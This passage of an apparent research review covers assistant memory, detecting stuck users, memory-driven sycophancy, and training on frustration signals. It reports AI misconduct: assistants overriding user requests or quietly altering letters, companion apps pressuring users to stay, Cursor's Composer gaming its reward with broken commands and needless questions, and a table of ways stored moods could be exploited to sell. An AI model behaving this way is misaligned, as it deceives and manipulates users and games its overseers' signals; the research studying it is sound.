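In one case, a user had objected to an unrequested reminder, and all three systems had stored the objection. When they searched their memories, one retrieved the old reminder but not the objection, and the other two retrieved only unrelated details of past events. All three then wrongly chose to contact the user often. A search for the shop owner's "refund total" could fail in the same way if it returned the old formulas but not her remark that they had stopped working.

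### Outdated memories and unfinished tasks

An assistant can also find a memory that is no longer true. Uddin and colleagues built a test called Memora to measure this. Its simulated users change their preferences, update their plans and cancel tasks over a week, a month or three months. Each question comes with a list of current facts that the reply should include and outdated ones that it should leave out. The score is

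score = max(0, P − λ(1 − F)),

where P is the share of current facts in the reply and F is the share of outdated facts that the reply leaves out. The weight λ is the number of outdated facts on the list divided by the total number of facts on it.

Suppose a reply about the refund problem should include three current facts and leave out the old claim that the formula now works. If it includes the three facts and the old claim, P = 1, F = 0 and λ = 1/4, so the score is 0.75. That is too high for a stuck problem, because the outdated claim could persuade the shop owner to stop looking for the cause.

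Uddin and colleagues tested six memory systems. On average, the systems lost about 12% of their points to the penalty for outdated facts after a week of history and 29% after three months. They also struggled with questions that required information from several sessions, such as how much of a monthly budget was left. The best score on these questions was 30 out of 100 after a week and 11 after three months. The researchers examined 25 wrong answers to such questions, and in all of them the system had missed some of the relevant entries.

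All six systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so newer models may do better. The histories are also unusually dense, averaging 155 sessions in a single week. But detecting a stuck problem also requires combining information from several sessions and dropping claims that later events disproved.

*MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants use memory to act correctly. Its 161 tasks involve services such as reservations and orders, and some users return to unfinished requests or change their minds between sessions. To pass, the assistant must leave the database in the right state, give the right answer and use the right tools in the right order. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, passed 78.3% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 47.8% all three times.

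The most common failure was skipping a check, such as looking up the user's current membership benefits. Merin and colleagues conclude that the models treated information from old sessions as current. The test counts a skipped check as a failure even when the final result is right, so some of these failures did no harm. But the shop owner's assistant must check whether the total is still correct, even if its notes show that it was correct when she left.

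Tests that score only the final answer can't show which part of the memory failed. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores recording, updating and finding memories separately. Four commercial models answered 91.2% of questions correctly on average when given the right memories, but only 57.4% when they had to build and search their own memory. They had recorded only about 18% of what they should have. The problem may also grow with time. In the 25-session histories of *Memorizing Who, Knowing How*, the share of memory failures that involved a connection between memories rose from 59.8% in early sessions to 72.9% in late ones.

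### A test for stuck problems

None of these tests scores whether an assistant recognises that a user is stuck, and no other published test appears to. *OptionWorld* (2026) comes close because it tests whether assistants discover users' needs and keep following up over several days, but it doesn't distinguish people whose problem keeps coming back from people who return for harmless reasons.

A test could do this with a simulated user whose problem has a hidden, lasting cause. For the shop owner, a program would generate three months of refunds and a weekly bank file that lists each refund twice. A language model would play the owner. It would be given the file and the wrong total but not the cause. Whenever the assistant changed the formula, the program would apply the new version to the next week's file. If the total looked wrong, the owner would open a new session.

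The simulated user should describe the problem differently each time, as real users do. *AvalancheBench* (2026), a test of how well AI analyses company data, does this in its simulated support tickets. Customers who can't recover their login write about "SMS fallback" before a software release and a "backup code loop" after it, although the problem is the same. A multi-session test also needs many hidden causes besides duplicate refunds, which its designers could take from real complaints. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) similarly built 2,500 scenarios from messages to airlines, shops and other companies.

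Each stuck user needs matched controls, who return equally often, at similar intervals and in a similar tone. Otherwise an assistant could score well by flagging everyone who comes back four times or sounds annoyed. The simulated users could include these:

| Simulated user | Why they return | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| Shop owner | The bank lists every refund twice | Flag the problem and look for the cause |
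| Second shop owner | She wants a new column in the same spreadsheet each week | No flag |
| Third shop owner | She has several unrelated questions that all mention refunds | No flag |
| Novelist | He enjoys revising the same chapter | No flag |
| Visa applicant | The consulate hasn't decided | Flag the problem, but don't invent a repair |

The visa applicant's case tests whether the assistant can recognise a cause it has no power to change. Her case isn't a control, because her problem really is stuck.

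The sessions have to run live because the assistant's actions affect what happens next. An assistant that asks for the bank's file on the first day may solve the problem at once, so the owner never returns. But this makes it hard to compare how well assistants detect repeated failure, since better assistants would have fewer stuck users to detect. A second version could give every assistant the same two failed sessions and start from the third. Li and colleagues use a similar method to test every memory system on the same changes in a user's preferences.

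The test also needs a definition of what counts as a flag. Asking "Is this user stuck?" would test recall, and the results in *MemUse* suggest that an assistant might answer correctly but ignore the answer in conversation. The assistant could instead mark the status of each problem in a private record, while a separate judge checks whether the assistant tries something new, such as asking for the bank's file.

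Running each assistant with no memory, then with its own memory, and then with a correct record of the issue would help locate the source of its mistakes. If it still repeats a failed repair when given the correct record, better storage won't solve the problem.

### What to measure

The first measure is how quickly the assistant notices:

detection delay = session of the first flag − first session that reveals a failed repair.

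It becomes clear in the shop owner's second session that the first repair failed, so a flag in her fourth session has a delay of two sessions. An average delay can mislead because it leaves out users whom the assistant never flags. An assistant that flags 10 of 100 stuck users immediately and misses the other 90 has an average delay of zero. The test should also report the share of all stuck users whom the assistant has flagged by the end of each session.

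The false alarm rate is the share of controls that the assistant flags at any point. An assistant could eliminate its detection delay by flagging everyone who returns, so a fair comparison sets the same limit on this rate for every assistant, whether or not it uses a sequential test. A strict limit requires many controls. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 controls with no false alarms, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. The controls should also cover many situations, because 300 versions of the same novelist would reveal little about the false alarm rate for other users.

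A test with equal numbers of stuck users and controls will make the flags look more reliable than they would be in practice. Suppose an assistant flags 80% of stuck users and 5% of controls. In the test, 94% of its flags would be right, but that would fall to 46% in practice if only 5% of returning users are stuck.

Another measure is the number of sessions until the problem is solved. The test has to include users who give up and count their problems as unsolved. Suppose one assistant solves the problem for 90 of 100 users in an average of three sessions, while another drives 60 of 100 users away and solves it for the other 40 in two sessions. If the test counted only solved problems, the second assistant would look faster.

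Finally, the test should measure whether the problem returns. The program can keep producing bank files for two months after the owner's last visit and compare her total with the true one each week. The files should include cases where a formula that simply removes matching amounts gives the wrong total, such as two separate $40 refunds in one week or a single refund spread over two files. The program would then record a failure even if the owner stopped coming back.

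Even an automatic check can miss what matters to people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had people play customers in a common test of customer-service agents. People judged that 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check were successful, and that 33% of those that passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. For the shop owner, the check should compare her books with her bank account.

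### What simulated users get wrong

Simulated users make long tests affordable, but they are easier to help than people. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Very short messages made up 29% of people's turns but only 1% of the GPT-4o simulator's. The simulators also gave more information at once and used less accusatory language when something went wrong.

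Anger is especially rare in simulations. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), people expressed frustration or hostility in 3.2% of their utterances and simulated users in 0.1%. The human sample had only 154 utterances, so the 3.2% figure is rough. Still, a detector that relies on angry language would find little to detect in a test with simulated users.

Simulated users are also less likely than real ones to leave. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 real conversations between customers of a Chinese matchmaking service and an AI sales agent. A model read the start of each conversation and wrote the customer's next message. It was quite good at imitating customers who eventually paid. But when it imitated those who never paid, it asked about the price where the real customers said "not now" and stopped. Resistance appeared in 25.1% of this group's real messages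 and 13.5% of the simulated ones.

Telling the model that it could lose interest made its simulated customers less eager overall, but those based on real buyers lost interest too. In a test of stuck problems, simulated users who return after every failure would make slow detection look harmless. A program, rather than the model, could decide when the user gives up, using probabilities from real usage data.

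Another difficulty is that the model playing the user may draw on knowledge that a real user lacks. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real and simulated replies at the same points in ChatGPT conversations. Real users objected to 20.5% of replies that challenged their position and 8.2% of those that agreed with it. One GPT simulator objected to 27.1% of each. Its objections depended much more on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant agreed with a false claim by the user, the simulator objected 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. It sometimes corrected the claim it was supposed to believe.

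A simulator like this could ruin the test by pointing out the flaw in a formula when the real shop owner would have thanked the assistant. Hiding the cause from the simulator helps only if it can't work out the cause itself. Other simulators that Huang tested responded to disagreement more like people do, though several objected too often overall. The designers would therefore need to check each simulator before using it.

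A detector that treats repetition as a sign of failure could perform differently with people than in tests with simulated users. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that 33.3% of user messages in its human comparison conversations only repeated earlier information. When ordinary assistants were told to play a user, the figure was between 35.8% and 57.4%.

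Better simulators can write more convincingly. In *PersonaForge* (2026), human judges correctly distinguished real users from simulated ones 51.6% of the time, about the same as chance. But they judged single transcripts with an average of six user messages. A simulated user could pass as human in each session and still return more often over a month than a real user would.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulators and then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people, to check whether the agents rank in the same order. For stuck problems, a human trial would have to last several weeks. This needn't be very expensive, since each participant in *MemUse* received about $80 for four months. The researchers would have to plant the problems, because too few would arise naturally in a trial of that size. They could give people a practice spreadsheet and a new bank file each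 week, so that the hidden error never affects anyone's real accounts. They would still learn little about when users give up, because people who are paid to return usually will.

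## How stored memories can bias and manipulate

An assistant that recognises when a user is stuck on a problem has to remember a lot about them, including their failed attempts and perhaps their frustration. Those memories can make its answers less accurate or lead it to override what the user now wants. A company could also use them to influence users against their own interests. Researchers have studied the effect on accuracy most directly, while the evidence on manipulation comes mainly from experiments without long-term memory.

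### Less accurate answers

Suppose the shop owner says her refund formula is broken, and the assistant replies that the bank's file may be the real cause. If the memory system saves only "the user's refund formula is broken", the next session starts from her mistaken belief. Because of this memory, the assistant may repair the formula again and leave her problem unsolved.

This is a form of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or please the user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate or harms the user's interests. Memory can carry a user's belief into conversations where the user never mentions it. Sycophancy can also occur without memory, as OpenAI's overly flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed.

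Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, measured this effect with a test called MIST. They took 598 questions about science, medicine and morals that had known answers. For each one, a model wrote a plausible misconception that would lead to a wrong answer. Two copies of a model then acted out a conversation between an assistant and a user who held that misconception. Afterwards, the model under test answered the question with no history, with the full conversation, or with notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it. The sycophancy rate is

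P(y = b | y₀ = c),

where y is the model's answer, b is the wrong answer that fits the misconception, y₀ is the model's answer without any history, and c is the correct answer. The rate therefore covers only questions that the model could answer correctly on its own. GPT-5.2 had these rates:

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
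| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

All five models tested were more sycophantic with memory systems. On the moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's sycophancy rate rose from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0. These questions came from a collection that excludes controversial norms, so the models weren't simply respecting a reasonable difference of opinion.

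The failure rates are much higher in PersistBench, a set of 500 test cases in which Pulipaka and colleagues gave models 4 to 16 memories before a question. In 200 cases, the memories include a belief or trait that shouldn't affect the answer. In another 200, they include details from an unrelated part of the user's life, such as memories of school before a question about health. The other 100 test whether the model uses memories that would help. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 97% for beliefs and traits and 53% for unrelated details. GPT-5.2 did best, failing 59% and 4% of these cases, respectively.

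The researchers used a search procedure to find cases that made models fail, and counted a case as a failure if any one of three replies was bad. These figures therefore don't show how often assistants fail in ordinary use. The memories were still a major cause of the failures. When the researchers swapped the memories at random between the cases about unrelated details, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12.

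*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when a memory should affect their answers. In three of its five tasks, the memory should not decide the answer, because the question is purely factual, the user's preference applies to something else, or verified evidence contradicts the memory. In the other two, the model must choose a current preference over an outdated one, or use a valid preference to personalise its reply.

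Without memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3% of the factual questions correctly. With each of seven memory systems, its accuracy fell to between 56.3% and 63.4%, and its sycophancy rate rose from 18.7% to between 32.0% and 42.7%. In three of the systems, about 61% of errors occurred after the system had found the relevant memory, so better search would not have prevented most of them.

### Extracted notes and full histories

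Extraction can increase sycophancy by leaving out corrections. Many memory systems collect the user's statements, since their purpose is to learn about the user, so they can store a misconception without the correction that followed it.

Bensal and colleagues tested this by changing how the assistant responded to the misconception in the original conversation. With Mem0, the later sycophancy rate on moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the misconception (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). When the user accepted the criticism, the rate fell to 6.9%, because the correction was then among the user's statements. Zep seems to keep more of what the assistant says, and its rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7% when the assistant criticised the misconception.

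Shortening the conversation doesn't by itself explain the sycophancy. When the researchers replaced Mem0's notes with summaries that covered both speakers and were about as short as typical notes, the sycophancy rate fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and accuracy on a recall test rose slightly, from 73.6% to 75.7%. The way a system presents the text also matters. The sycophancy rate was 21.4% when the model received the whole conversation in the memory format, and 12.6% when it received the same conversation with minimal instructions.

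However, keeping the full history is not always safe. On Xiang and colleagues' factual questions, DeepSeek's sycophancy rate was 32.7% with the full dialogue, about the same as with the best memory systems. When verified evidence contradicted a memory, the much smaller Qwen3-8B answered correctly in only 0.7% of cases with the full dialogue, compared with 25.9% with the memory system A-Mem.

A full history may help mainly when it contains a correction. In MIST, models that saw the whole conversation had a sycophancy rate of 5.3% on moral questions if the assistant had criticised the misconception, but 15.5% if the assistant had supported it. The shop owner's transcripts contain four sessions in which the assistant accepted that the formula was at fault, so rereading them could reinforce the mistake. Her issue record should say that she believes the formula is broken, not that it is.

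### Overriding what the user wants now

An accurate memory can also lead an assistant to disregard an instruction. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, calls this relational schema lock-in. A relational schema is the assistant's accumulated understanding of a user and how to help them. Lock-in occurs when the assistant lets that understanding override the user's current instruction without permission.

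A record of repeated attempts could easily have this effect. In one of the public reports Yang collected, a user asked an assistant for one more image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant listed the images the user had already tried that day, described the requests as procrastination and refused. In another report, a programmer was delighted when an assistant refused to write a complete piece of code. The programmer wanted to learn and had told the assistant not to do this at the start of the project.

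Yang then ran a controlled test of six models. Each spent ten rounds talking to a simulated executive about removing an employee named Alex. The executive then asked for a document that went against the position they had reached, such as an offer to reinstate Alex. The models wrote the document in 197 of 270 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest count, with 4 of 45, and GPT-5.5 had the highest, with all 45. When five of the models received the requests without the history, they wrote all 130 documents. Of the 197 documents written after a conversation, 71 contained changes that the executive hadn't asked for, such as an added apology.

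To find out how this affects people, Yang asked 360 participants to manage an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup. Each worked with an assistant on a letter recommending the startup to other investors. Later in the story, a major investor pulled out. The participants chose to withdraw as well, and asked the assistant for a letter cancelling their investment. The assistant's replies were scripted, and each participant received one of six at random:

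| The assistant's response | Sent any letter | Sent the cancellation they had asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the cancellation letter | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Questions the decision and cites the participant's main reason for investing | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Questions the decision without citing that reason | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Asks whether the participant wants its opinion first | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| Openly resists and cites their shared history | 59.6% | 59.6% |
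| Writes a letter that only suspends the investment | 86.7% | 11.7% |

Open resistance stopped many people from sending a letter, but those who sent one sent the right one. When the assistant quietly changed the letter, nearly everyone completed the task, but 45 of 60 participants (75%) sent the suspension letter. Eleven of those 45 said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. Participants also didn't feel challenged. On a seven-point scale, they rated how much the assistant had questioned their decision at 2.57 on average, compared with 2.52 among those who received the correct letter. A company that measured only completed tasks would have counted the altered letters as successes.

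Real users might read a letter about their own money more carefully. Participants could ask for changes but couldn't edit the text themselves. Many were also unsure what they wanted, since 43.3% of those who received the correct letter later said they would prefer to suspend. There was no detectable difference between citing the shared history and questioning the decision in general terms. Yang used long conversations rather than memories kept between sessions, so the effect of persistent memory remains untested.

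The experiment suggests that an assistant shouldn't use a record of failed repairs to override a user's request. If the shop owner still wants the quick patch after hearing that earlier ones failed, the assistant should write it. It shouldn't withhold the formula until she sends the bank's file, or give her a redesigned spreadsheet and call it the patch. Even a polite question first can stop people from finishing, so Yang recommends such pauses only when the stakes are high enough.

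### What a record of failures and moods reveals

In these cases, the assistant may be trying to help, but someone could also use the same memories to manipulate the user. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. Rational persuasion, by contrast, gives people facts and reasons they can examine.

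A record of failures and moods could show a seller when a user's reasoning is weakest and what has worked on them before:

| Stored information | What it could suggest | How a seller could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Late sessions with increasingly short messages | The user is tired | Make an offer when they are unlikely to compare prices |
| More frequent visits and no mention of other help | The user is dependent on the assistant | Warn them that they will struggle if they cancel |
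| Replies that ended earlier complaints | The user responds to certain appeals | Use the same kind of appeal to sell something |

Some of these guesses would be wrong. For example, a user who writes at midnight may work nights. But a seller could still profit if enough of the guesses were right.

Suppose the assistant's maker also sells bookkeeping software that would remove the shop owner's duplicate refunds. The assistant could reasonably tell her so and explain the price. It would be manipulating her if it waited until her fourth failure, late in the evening, and then falsely told her the offer was about to expire.

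Existing memories already contain some of the information that a manipulator would need. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) found 2,050 memory entries belonging to 65 of the 80 ChatGPT users who had donated their conversation histories. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without an explicit request, and 52% contained psychological information. One entry recorded that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family. Another recorded that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors, a dependence that a manipulator could exploit.

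The 52% figure covers much more than moods, though. Nearly three quarters of the psychological entries recorded a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. Emotions appeared in 14% of the psychological entries, or about 7% of all entries. The researchers identified users' requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some that were phrased differently. A model labelled the psychological content, and its labels closely matched those of two researchers on a sample.

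Researchers have also designed a memory specifically for persuasion. The system that Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT*, built for selling car insurance keeps a record of each customer's trust, price sensitivity, readiness to buy and past negotiations. It updates its estimate of trust as the conversation proceeds:

Tₜ = γTₜ₋₁ + (1 − γ)sₜ,

where sₜ is the sign of trust in the latest exchange and γ sets how much the old estimate counts. A high γ makes the estimate change slowly. The system also records which kinds of appeal it was using when the customer moved closer to buying, such as logical arguments or emotional ones. Another model compares possible replies and notes why the best one should work on that customer. The seller's model receives these notes with later messages, so it can adapt to each customer without further training.

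The test used 60 simulated customers who renewed their insurance over about ten years. In years with a major event, such as an accident or the loss of a job, emotional appeals became slightly stronger and logical ones slightly weaker. With a small model, the system scored 4.10 out of 5 for persuasive appeal, compared with 3.79 for the best alternative. With a larger model, it scored 4.74, compared with 4.68 for a method that only kept summaries of past conversations. Another model gave these scores, and the study did not measure real purchases, so it shows only that such a memory is easy to build.

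### Experiments on persuasion

Experiments with real people have had mixed results on whether personal information makes AI more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites four studies with 1,788 participants in which personalised messages from ChatGPT were more influential than general ones. It also describes a debate experiment with 900 people in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponent, had 81.2% higher odds of persuading them than a human debater without that information.

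Other studies found that personalisation didn't make assistants more persuasive, or even made them less so. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, gave 407 people an expert recommendation about flood protection in a fictional city, and an assistant then argued against it. The assistant was most persuasive when its tone was neutral and it didn't mention the person's background. Explaining its arguments through their job or hobbies made it less persuasive, and so did a warm tone, although combining the two restored its influence. In every version, most people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat. Yazan and colleagues also cite a study of 77,000 people in which personalisation didn't help. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised donations in one of two experiments.

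The results may depend on the kind of personal information. Many of these experiments used age, occupation, hobbies or political views, which may have little to do with why someone accepts an argument. Yazan and colleagues cite other researchers who argue that deeper psychological traits should work better. A history of someone's failures is even more informative because it records how that person reacted under pressure. The assistant in the flood experiment also announced that it was using the person's background, but a manipulator would hide this.

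Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested a chatbot that used hidden signals of a person's current state. Twenty-four people wore a headset and debated their own opinions with the chatbot. In half of the conversations, it received their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer how they felt and adapt its tone. Before participants knew about this, they rated the adaptive chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Across the whole study, people moved towards the chatbot's view in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without them.

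That result only indirectly supports the worry about exploiting moods. The sample was small, and the extra instructions may have contributed to the effect. The chatbot also used bodily signals during a single conversation, which are very different from a written record of frustration over several weeks.

Manipulation can also be hard to detect from an assistant's wording. Akbulut and colleagues studied 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India who talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read information cards. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had a hidden goal but no such instruction. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's beliefs and actions. A company that counted only manipulative phrases could therefore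 misjudge its assistant's influence.

Some companion apps use emotional pressure to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined 1,200 replies from six apps to simulated users who had just said goodbye. The tactics included suggesting that the user's departure would hurt the chatbot, pressing the user with questions and ignoring the farewell. Yang cites this as evidence that such appeals can prolong engagement. With persistent memory, an app could learn which appeal makes each user stay. In *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest influence on behaviour, and some effects remained a week later.

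No published experiment appears to have tested whether an assistant becomes better at persuading a real person when given that person's history of failures and moods. The case for safeguards is therefore indirect. It relies on the sensitivity of the information that memories contain and on evidence that AI can persuade people even without that information.

### Limits on what assistants store and use

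An assistant should store attempts and outcomes rather than traits. To solve the refund problem, it needs a record that excluding duplicates failed on the next export, not an entry saying that the shop owner is anxious about money or easily reassured. If a detector has to track how often a user triggers false alarms, it can store that figure where the model that writes replies can't read it. Temporary safety notes need their own rules.

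This limit reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. A record of four attempts at a letter to a debt collector reveals that someone is in debt, even if it never mentions how they feel. Users can hide some details by rewording their requests. Dash and colleagues built a tool that turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. More than 94% of its rewritten requests no longer tied the sensitive information to the user. But a general question also gives the assistant less context for its answer.

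Leaving sensitive information out of memory is more reliable than filtering it later. Pulipaka and colleagues gave models only the memories whose wording was similar enough to the question. The strictest filter cut the sycophancy failure rate from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, instructing models to be careful with memories helped when evidence contradicted a memory but reduced accuracy on personalised requests by 13 to 21 percentage points. Asking the model "Are you sure?" made its answers worse on average.

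Expiry dates help because old entries can interfere with new ones. Qwen3-8B answered 53.1% of questions correctly when Mem0 retrieved only a user's updated preference, but 26.4% when it also retrieved the old one. The two groups contained different questions, so some of the gap may come from their difficulty. The right expiry date depends on the entry. A note about someone's mood could expire at the end of the session, while an issue record has to last for weeks if it concerns a weekly export and for months if it concerns a visa application. The expiry period should be counted from the latest attempt, or a long-running problem would disappear from memory while the user still needed help with it.

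Users should be able to see and correct what the assistant has stored. When users withdrew their misconceptions, Mem0's sycophancy rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%, which suggests that corrections can work well. But people can correct only the entries they know about. ChatGPT lets users review and delete memories, yet the users with stored memories in Dash and colleagues' study had an average of about 32 entries each and had asked for almost none of them. Some entries were guesses, such as "User likes Nirvana," which ChatGPT stored after one person asked for bands like Nirvana.

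Showing users a stored entry when it affects a reply would help. When the assistant mentions the failed repairs to the shop owner, it could include a link for correcting its notes. A general notice that the assistant uses memory is less useful, because it doesn't show what influenced a particular reply. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the adaptive chatbot's advantage in persuasiveness ratings fell to 0.33 points after participants learned about the sensing, but the chatbot's effect on their opinions did not clearly change. The disclosure always came halfway through, so the lower ratings may also reflect the order of the conversations.

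Companies should also ban the use of these records to sell products or keep customers. They can block sales software from reading the records, but that isn't enough if the assistant reads them and also recommends paid products. An auditor could test this by sending the assistant the same request with and without signs of frustration in the record. If the assistant promotes the paid product more often when the record shows frustration, the ban isn't working. The assistant could still mention a product that would fix the problem, as long as it bases the suggestion on the cause of the problem and not on the user's mood. The ban should also cover training, since a model rewarded for purchases or longer conversations could learn to exploit the record without anyone telling it to.

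### Manipulation and emotion in EU law

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, but only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Selling a tired shop owner a $10 subscription probably wouldn't meet that threshold. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society, so they count less serious outcomes in their tests. The Act lists vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Serious debt might qualify, but frustration after three failed repairs probably wouldn't.

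The Act's rules on emotion recognition also leave a gap. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. Typed words aren't biometric data, so a detector that infers frustration from text alone appears to fall outside the definition. A voice assistant that infers frustration from someone's tone could fall within it, even if both systems add the same note to the user's record.

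The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies whether an emotion came from a voice or a text. It gives people the right to a copy of their personal data, which is how the participants in Dash and colleagues' study obtained their ChatGPT histories. It also has a special category for sensitive information such as health data, which the researchers found in the memories of 35% of participants. A copy lets a user find an entry about their loneliness, but it doesn't show whether that entry influenced what the assistant later tried to sell them.

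## What happens when a model is trained to reduce frustration

An assistant can learn to manipulate users even if its maker only wants to help them. If a company trains its model to reduce frustration, the model could learn to prevent complaints without solving the problems behind them.

### Observing a signal and rewarding it

A company can monitor complaints by counting them and investigating any change, as Anthropic does with its dashboard of swearing in Claude Code. A company can also reward a model for fewer complaints by including the count in the reward signal, the score that training pushes the model to increase. Training then reinforces any behaviour that lowers the count, whether or not it helps the user.

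In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts whether a user will react to a reply with a heart, and used its score both to evaluate and to train Meta's assistant. Across ten versions of the assistant that had not been trained on this score, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts in live tests.

They then trained new versions to raise the predicted score, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions and sometimes said goodbye for no reason. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. After training, the share of replies containing "bye"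 rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and hearts became a worse guide to whether a reply was useful.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains the general problem. Developers use data to estimate what people value, then train a model to maximise that estimate. Even if the estimate fits the original data well, training can push the model towards replies that score highly without being equally useful.

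A simple calculation shows how a rare behaviour can spread. Many training methods, including the kind that *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses, raise the reward while penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The ideal result of such training is

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π₀(y) is the probability of reply y before training, π(y) is its probability afterwards, and r(y) is its reward. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

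Suppose the shop owner's assistant patches her formula 90% of the time, finds the real cause 6% of the time, and reassures her 4% of the time that small differences are normal. The reward is the probability that she doesn't complain, which is 20%, 90% and 95% respectively. With β = 0.1, the trained assistant finds the cause 47% of the time and reassures her 52% of the time. Training has made it much more useful, but reassurance is now its most common response because it prevents slightly more complaints. Halving β, which lets training change the model more, raises reassurance to 64% and lowers finding the cause to 36%.

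### Four ways for complaints to fall

Suppose 100 users bring a problem to an assistant. The old model solves it for 40 of them, and the other 60 come back to complain. Four new models each halve the number of complaints. The reward is minus the share of users who complain.

| Model | Solved | Unsolved, no complaint | Complain again | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 0 | 60 | −0.60 |
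| Solves more problems | 70 | 0 | 30 | −0.30 |
| Placates users | 40 | 30 | 30 | −0.30 |
| Lowers their expectations | 40 | 30 | 30 | −0.30 |
| Drives them away | 40 | 30 | 30 | −0.30 |

The shop owner could be in any of these groups. The assistant might find the duplicate rows or convince her that her books never need to match the bank exactly. She might decide that it can't handle refunds and use it only for birthday messages, or she might switch to another assistant. The reward is the same in each case because it depends only on complaints.

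Some users lower their expectations. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who felt ChatGPT was manipulating them with flattery, stopped conversing with it, and used it only for practical tasks.

Users may also seem less distressed because they reveal less. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) found this in simulated conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. For each reply, the software chose whichever of four candidates was most likely to make the user agree. The share of user messages with signs of distress fell by 2.9 percentage points, and the users' predicted likelihood of returning rose. But their messages were 2.4 words shorter on average, and the researchers concluded that the users were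 disclosing less rather than feeling better.

### Cursor's live training

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, trains its model Composer on the reactions of people using it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. Software collects billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from users' sessions and converts the users' reactions into rewards. Cursor then adjusts the model, tests it for regressions and releases it to users. The loop takes about five hours, so nearly all the reactions are to the version being trained.

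In a live test of Composer 1.5, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and a measure of whether the agent's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%. Delays also fell by 10.3%, which may have pleased users even if the code was no better. The company gave no sample sizes or margins of error.

One way Composer learned to avoid bad scores was to send broken commands on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model sent an invalid command to a tool, such as one that reads files, so those examples couldn't lower Composer's score. Cursor now counts them as failures.

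Composer also learned to ask needless clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Its editing rate would have dropped sharply if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward.

Both exploits follow from a simple incentive. Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure costs 1 point, and avoiding the task earns 0. If the chance of success is p, the average reward for trying is

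p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

This is negative when p is below one half, so the model scores better by avoiding the task. Cursor hasn't published its actual values, but any reward that treats avoidance as neutral can have this effect. The effect is especially harmful for stuck problems, where earlier attempts have failed and the next may well fail too. The reward also needs to distinguish evasive questions from useful ones, such as asking the shop owner for the bank's file.

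### Whether users expose the exploits

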